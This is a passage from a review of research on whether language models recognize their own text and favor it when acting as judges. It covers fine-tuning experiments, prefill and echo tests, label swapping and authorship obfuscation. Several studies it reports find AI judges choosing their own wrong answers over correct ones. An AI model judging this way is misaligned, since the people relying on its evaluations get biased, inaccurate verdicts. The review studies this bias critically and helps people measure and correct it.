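The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. It was also absent in the base version of OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. It appeared once the model had learned to imitate example answers, but only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. After training on people's preferences between answers, it appeared everywhere. G. and Lindsey measured confidence rather than choices, so they did not test Davidson and colleagues' "self is best" conjecture.

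Part of the mechanism seems to be fairly simple. G. and Lindsey added one word at a time to a text and compared its surprise *S*, meaning how improbable the model had found it, with the entropy *H* just before. The change in entropy roughly followed

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*,

so a word more surprising than expected made the model less confident about the next one. At the start of a chat reply *β* was strongly negative, which means that confidence rose even after a word exactly as surprising as expected. A model's own text contains few surprises for it, so its confidence builds up. This is a reaction to its own text, and G. and Lindsey call it implicit recognition, but it doesn't require the model to represent who the author is or to be able to report it.

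### The Assistant as the "self"

In a follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence news summaries one at a time and asked whether it had written each one. The model gave "me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones, distinguishing them far better than Llama 3 8B had. However, it was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries, perhaps because it could have written them. The samples were small, with about 30 summaries per source.

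G. then told the model to play 22 characters, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and write summaries as each one. In its normal role as the Assistant, the model claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 but the pirate's with a probability of only 0.05. The further a character was from the Assistant in the model's activations, the less often the Assistant claimed that character's summaries (a correlation of −0.88).

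When the model was playing a character, it usually claimed to have written that character's text, with an average probability of 0.78. Its claims to other characters' text were lopsided. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For the more distinctive characters, the best predictor of a claim was how much more confidently the model read the text in character than as the Assistant. G. suggests that the model in effect compares how likely the character and the Assistant are to have written the text, but calls the idea speculative.

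These results support Panickssery and colleagues on human text and help explain Davidson and colleagues' negative result. If a model recognizes its own text mainly by the Assistant's manner, it should struggle when every alternative comes from another company's assistant, as in the security-question test. This explanation is an inference from one model, and G. and Lindsey describe the models in their joint paper as well behind the frontier. The newest models in any of these studies are from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

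### Prefilled and echoed text

A model has more evidence about whether it wrote a text when the text is part of the current conversation. Developers can prefill a reply by writing its first words and letting the model continue. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the researcher prefilled Claude Opus 4.1's reply with an out-of-place word, "bread", and the model said it had not intended the word. When he inserted the model's internal representation of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended.

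G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food, prefilled its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked whether its answer had been prefilled. Across five such topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced its stored processing of the question with that of a question specifically about haggis (or the equivalent for the topic), and the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model was apparently comparing the prefilled answer with the one it had been about to give. This worked without the surprise signal behind the entropy effect, so the two kinds of recognition seem to be separate. The 2024 tests used fresh conversations, which contained no record of what the model had been about to write.

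Some critics consider the security-question test too constrained, especially because the model has little information about its rivals and can't use questions about its identity. An animal in front of a mirror has an easier task because its reflection is immediate and moves with it. The critics propose pasting a model's last reply back to it as the user's next message. Several chat models then identify the words as their own.

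Critics usually reply that a few lines of code could pass the echo test by checking whether a message matches the previous output, and nobody would say the code has a model of itself. Defenders answer that the message is labeled as coming from the user, so the model has to notice the match unprompted. Even so, the model can pass just by noticing the repetition. The echo test also has no equivalent of the dot on the animal's forehead in the mirror test, where the animal sees something about itself that it could not otherwise see.

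The security-question test is hard, as its critics say, though some models beat chance on it. An easier test that relies on the conversation would not settle the 2024 disagreement, because a model judge that receives an unsigned summary has no earlier message to compare it with.

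## Experiments on whether recognition causes preference

Panickssery et al. hypothesized that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. To test this, they trained two models to recognize their own summaries and checked whether the models' preference for those summaries also rose.

### The fine-tuning experiment

The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers split each collection's 1,000 articles in half, using 500 for training and 500 for testing.
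2. For each training article, they paired the model's own summary with summaries by the other two models and by a human.
3. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer "1" or "2", whichever marked the model's own summary. Some versions saw only 2 or 10 examples.
4. They gave each trained model the recognition question and the preference question on test articles from both collections. The training never included the preference question.

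As controls, Panickssery et al. trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. They trained two more copies, one to always answer "1" and one to answer at random. The table gives some of the results for GPT-3.5, scored by probability.

| What GPT-3.5 learned | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN/DailyMail recognition | CNN/DailyMail preference |
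|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmodified) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Authorship, 10 XSUM examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Authorship, full XSUM training set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Authorship, full CNN/DailyMail training set | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vowel count, CNN/DailyMail | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Readability, CNN/DailyMail | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
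| Always "1", or random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model's preference for its own text rose linearly with its ability to recognize that text, including on the dataset it had not trained on. The paper is best known for this correlation.

Panickssery et al. say that both models exceeded 90% recognition after training. That is about right for GPT-3.5, but Llama 2's scores after full training range from 0.45 to 0.79. After training on XSUM, though, Llama 2 was right on that dataset in 89% of the pairs where it chose the same summary in both orders. Some of the Llama 2 figures also conflict. The version trained on CNN/DailyMail to always answer "1" has a recognition score of 0.95 on that dataset, yet it reversed its choice in 98% of pairs when the order changed, and a pair with a reversed choice can't average more than 0.75. The case for a causal link therefore depends mainly on GPT-3.5.

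### Why the line may not show causation

Panickssery and colleagues take the control results as support for the claim that recognition causes preference, because the control models fall on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference as the models trained to identify authorship. The controls do show that fine-tuning alone doesn't raise self-preference, but the length result also suggests a different explanation for the line.

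Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two summaries lowered its recognition score on CNN/DailyMail from 0.48 to 0.17, even though this training teaches a model nothing about authorship. A model that could no longer recognize its own summaries would score 0.5, so the drop can't be a loss of ability. Presumably GPT-3.5's summaries were usually the shorter ones, and the model kept picking the longer summary even when asked which one it had written. It also did this when asked which summary it preferred.

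This carry-over is likely because the training, recognition and preference prompts all open with the same instructions about comparing summaries and answering only "1" or "2". A model that applies its trained rule to any such question will get nearly the same score on recognition and preference, whatever the rule is. Plotting the two scores for many such models would give a straight line even if recognition had no effect on preference. This is an inference from the published scores, and Panickssery et al. don't discuss it.

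Authorship training also changed how the models rated single summaries, which counts against carry-over as the whole explanation because this task involves no choice between two options. The researchers had the trained models rate each summary from 1 to 5, then divided a model's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for that summary and the one it was compared with, so 0.5 means equal ratings. On XSUM, GPT-3.5's share against human summaries rose from 0.53 to 0.75 after authorship training, which means it rated its own roughly three times as high. The change was much smaller against GPT-4's summaries, where the share rose from 0.50 to 0.53. Training on readability also raised the share against human summaries, to 0.62.

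The correlation also exists within individual unmodified models. GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary and its preference for that summary had a rank correlation of about 0.4. But the correlation was 0.73 on XSUM for Llama 2, which could barely recognize its own summaries. Evidently, a model can give similar answers to questions about authorship and preference even when it can't reliably identify its own text.

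Panickssery et al. also tried to rule out reverse causation, in which a model picks out its own summaries because they are better. If training had improved the models' writing, better summaries could explain both results. They had models compare summaries written before and after training. The average preference for the newer summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even 0.5, and it exceeded 0.51 in only 22% of cases. These figures exclude runs in which training had damaged the model's writing. The preprint reports summaries that consisted only of the characters "1" and "2", which shows how strongly the answer format could carry over to other tasks.

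The check makes it unlikely that better writing explains the correlation between recognition and preference, but it doesn't test whether preference can produce recognition. A more direct test would train a model to prefer its own summaries, without mentioning authorship, and measure whether its recognition score rises. If it rose just as much, the correlation wouldn't show which causes the other.

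Panickssery et al. claim only "initial evidence" for causation. They write that proving it would require tools that did not yet exist for examining a model's internal mechanisms, and that their controls can't show that a model prefers a particular text because it recognized that text.

This evidence is consistent with the security-question study, which tested only unmodified models. The released GPT-3.5 scored 0.48, and further training raised its score to 0.96 on the same summaries.

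### Human ratings and the "best answer" explanation

The preprint of the summary study contained little evidence against Davidson and colleagues' "best answer" explanation except the pair sum, which noise in a weak judge can inflate. For the NeurIPS version, Panickssery and colleagues added human ratings from 20 hired annotators with humanities degrees, collecting three judgments for each of 300 pairs of model-written summaries. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summary to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63%. They preferred GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time.

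The annotators ranked the three models in the order that the "best answer" explanation predicts. But the gaps were small, and Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the models' self-preference, especially GPT-4's, is out of proportion to the difference in quality.

The comparison needs some care, because GPT-4's average preference includes its choices against human-written summaries, which the annotators did not rate. On CNN/DailyMail the average was 0.912. Suppose that the three kinds of rival count equally and that GPT-4 always preferred its own summary to the human one. Its average against the other two models is then

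(3 × 0.912 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.87,

which is well above the annotators' average of 60%. The same calculation for XSUM gives only 0.56, so there the excess might come entirely from the comparisons with human summaries.

Even the CNN/DailyMail gap has an innocent explanation if the annotators were noisy. Suppose that GPT-4's summaries really were better in 87% of pairs and that each annotator spotted the better one 64% of the time. They would then choose GPT-4's summary in

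0.87 × 0.64 + 0.13 × 0.36 ≈ 60%

of cases. A more consistent judge with the same standard would choose it much more often without any favoritism. Telling two short news summaries apart is hard enough that accuracy of 64% doesn't seem far-fetched.

### Separating bias from quality

Answers to some tasks can be checked without relying on human taste. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and this preference was mostly justified. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

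When the same model's answer was wrong and the other was right, however, it still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. These figures are consistent with the 97% because the model was seldom wrong. Chen and colleagues call choosing one's own wrong answer over a correct one harmful self-preference, and found that it generally grew with a model's ability. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced it.

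A wrong choice of this kind needn't be favoritism, though, since a model that makes an algebra error may well miss it when checking the work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controls for this with the stand-ins described earlier, other models' answers that lost to the same rival. In 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded what the judges showed toward the stand-ins. Some large models still clearly favored their own answers over the stand-ins. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave its own wrong answers to factual questions 19 percentage points more probability than the stand-ins.

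The paper also repeats the summary test, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. When GPT-4's own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 gave it a probability of 47 to 49%. It gave the losing stand-ins 67 to 70%, so it showed no excess preference for its own text. GPT-3.5's results were similar. However, the stand-ins for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, which would hide some self-preference. The test also had only 59 such cases for GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail and 104 on XSUM. The result weakens but doesn't refute the claim that GPT-4 favored its summaries beyond their merit.

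Controlling for noise also changes which models look biased. *Beyond the Surface*, which compares the judge's choices with a "gold" verdict by three other models, found the largest bias in the smallest models. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the gold verdict did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion version. But a judge that guesses picks its own answer half the time, so it will show a "bias" of 42 points if its answers deserve to win only 8% of comparisons. The retest with stand-ins supports this explanation. The smallest Qwen gave its own inferior answers a probability of 49.8% and other models' inferior answers 50.0%, while the 14-billion version favored its own inferior answers by 9 points and the 32-billion version by 12.

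Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers of about equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, then subtracted how often the judge chose a designated answer when other models had written both.

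Eight models favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. If recognition generally produced favoritism, few models should disfavor their own answers, unless many either can't recognize their text or mark it down when they do.

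The subtraction does not seem to remove a judge's general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In the baseline, either of the two answers can be the designated one, so the judge's preferences cancel out and the baseline mostly reflects how often it makes the same choice when the order of the answers changes. A judge will therefore still appear biased toward itself if it likes its own style, or against itself if it dislikes it. The method controls for quality as judged by GPT-5 and Gemini, but a judge's preference for its own answers could still come from taste rather than recognition.

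### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that LLM judges favor text that is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the words of a text. They found that judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so self-preference could arise without the model recognizing the text as its own.

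Other results make it plausible that familiarity influences preference. G. and Lindsey found that each of five chat models was most confident when reading its own answers, which shows that a familiarity signal exists. Ackerman and Panickssery found that predictability explained little of Llama 3 8B's choices about authorship, but familiarity might still affect which text a model likes.

Familiarity explains the fine-tuning results less convincingly. The training taught GPT-3.5 which summaries to pick, and there is no obvious reason it would have made the model's old summaries much more predictable. Carry-over between similar questions explains the rise in preference more easily. For unmodified judges, a good test would compare texts that are equally predictable to the judge but have different authors.

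### True and false author labels

To vary the apparent author without changing the text, Panickssery and colleagues repeated the preference test with an author's name after each summary. The names were correct in one version and swapped in the other.

| Judge and collection | Preference for own text, correct labels | Preference for own text, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.73 | 0.32 |
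| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.46 | 0.40 |

On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's preference. The August 2026 experiment by Chae and colleagues removed differences in style and also found that judges raised scores for selections labeled as their own. These results are good evidence that a judge's belief about authorship can change its preference, but not that an unmodified judge forms such a belief from unlabeled text.

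On CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4's self-preference was strongest, the labels made little difference. It still gave its own summary 0.89 when the label named another author. Perhaps GPT-4 recognized its summary and ignored the false label, but it would also score this way if it preferred the summary for some other reason. Llama 2's scores didn't depend on whether the labels were correct, but adding either set of labels raised them from about 0.51 to 0.82 or higher, which is another reason to be wary of its figures.

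### Rewording text to hide its author

The summary study suggested rewording text so that a judge could no longer recognize it, then measuring whether the preference fell. Mahbub and Feng (2025) did this with five models in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. (Feng also co-wrote the summary study.) The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong.

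The researchers focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. In these pairs, judges that picked an answer as their own also tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63. This correlation is hard to interpret because a judge that still rates its wrong answer as correct may pick it both when asked which answer is its own and when asked which it prefers.

The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. Recognition fell, especially for the stronger judges, and the judges chose their own wrong answers less often. The replacements could have lowered the preference by making the explanations worse, so they also showed the altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. Those judges' choices changed much less, and human raters found the original and altered versions equally good.

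This is the best evidence so far that something specific to a judge's own text affects its preference, even when the judge has had no special training. It doesn't show that recognition is the cause. Synonyms that the judge would not have chosen also make its text less predictable to it, so a preference for familiar text would produce the same result.

Mahbub and Feng also tried the opposite manipulation, having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected recognition and preference to fall further, but both rose. They attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agreed with once the stylistic differences were gone. If so, the judge is behaving much as Davidson and colleagues described, saying it wrote the answer it thinks best, except that here that answer is wrong.

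To compare the effects of style and agreement, Mahbub and Feng had each judge write an argument for the rival's correct option and had the rival write one for the judge's wrong option. The judge then chose between the two. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the argument for it. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to self-recognition, but a stronger model may also have argued for the correct option more persuasively than its rival had, and then chosen it because the argument was better.

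*Beyond the Surface* had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. With an "attractive" style, the measured bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Style seems to account for much of that model's measured bias, but the rewriting removed both clues to authorship and familiar wording, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also repeated Mahbub and Feng's reading test on three models, before any rewording. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave 6 to 8 percentage points less probability to their own wrong answers than to the stand-ins. Only the larger Llama 4 Scout favored its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points. The two smaller judges apparently had no excess self-preference for recognition to explain.
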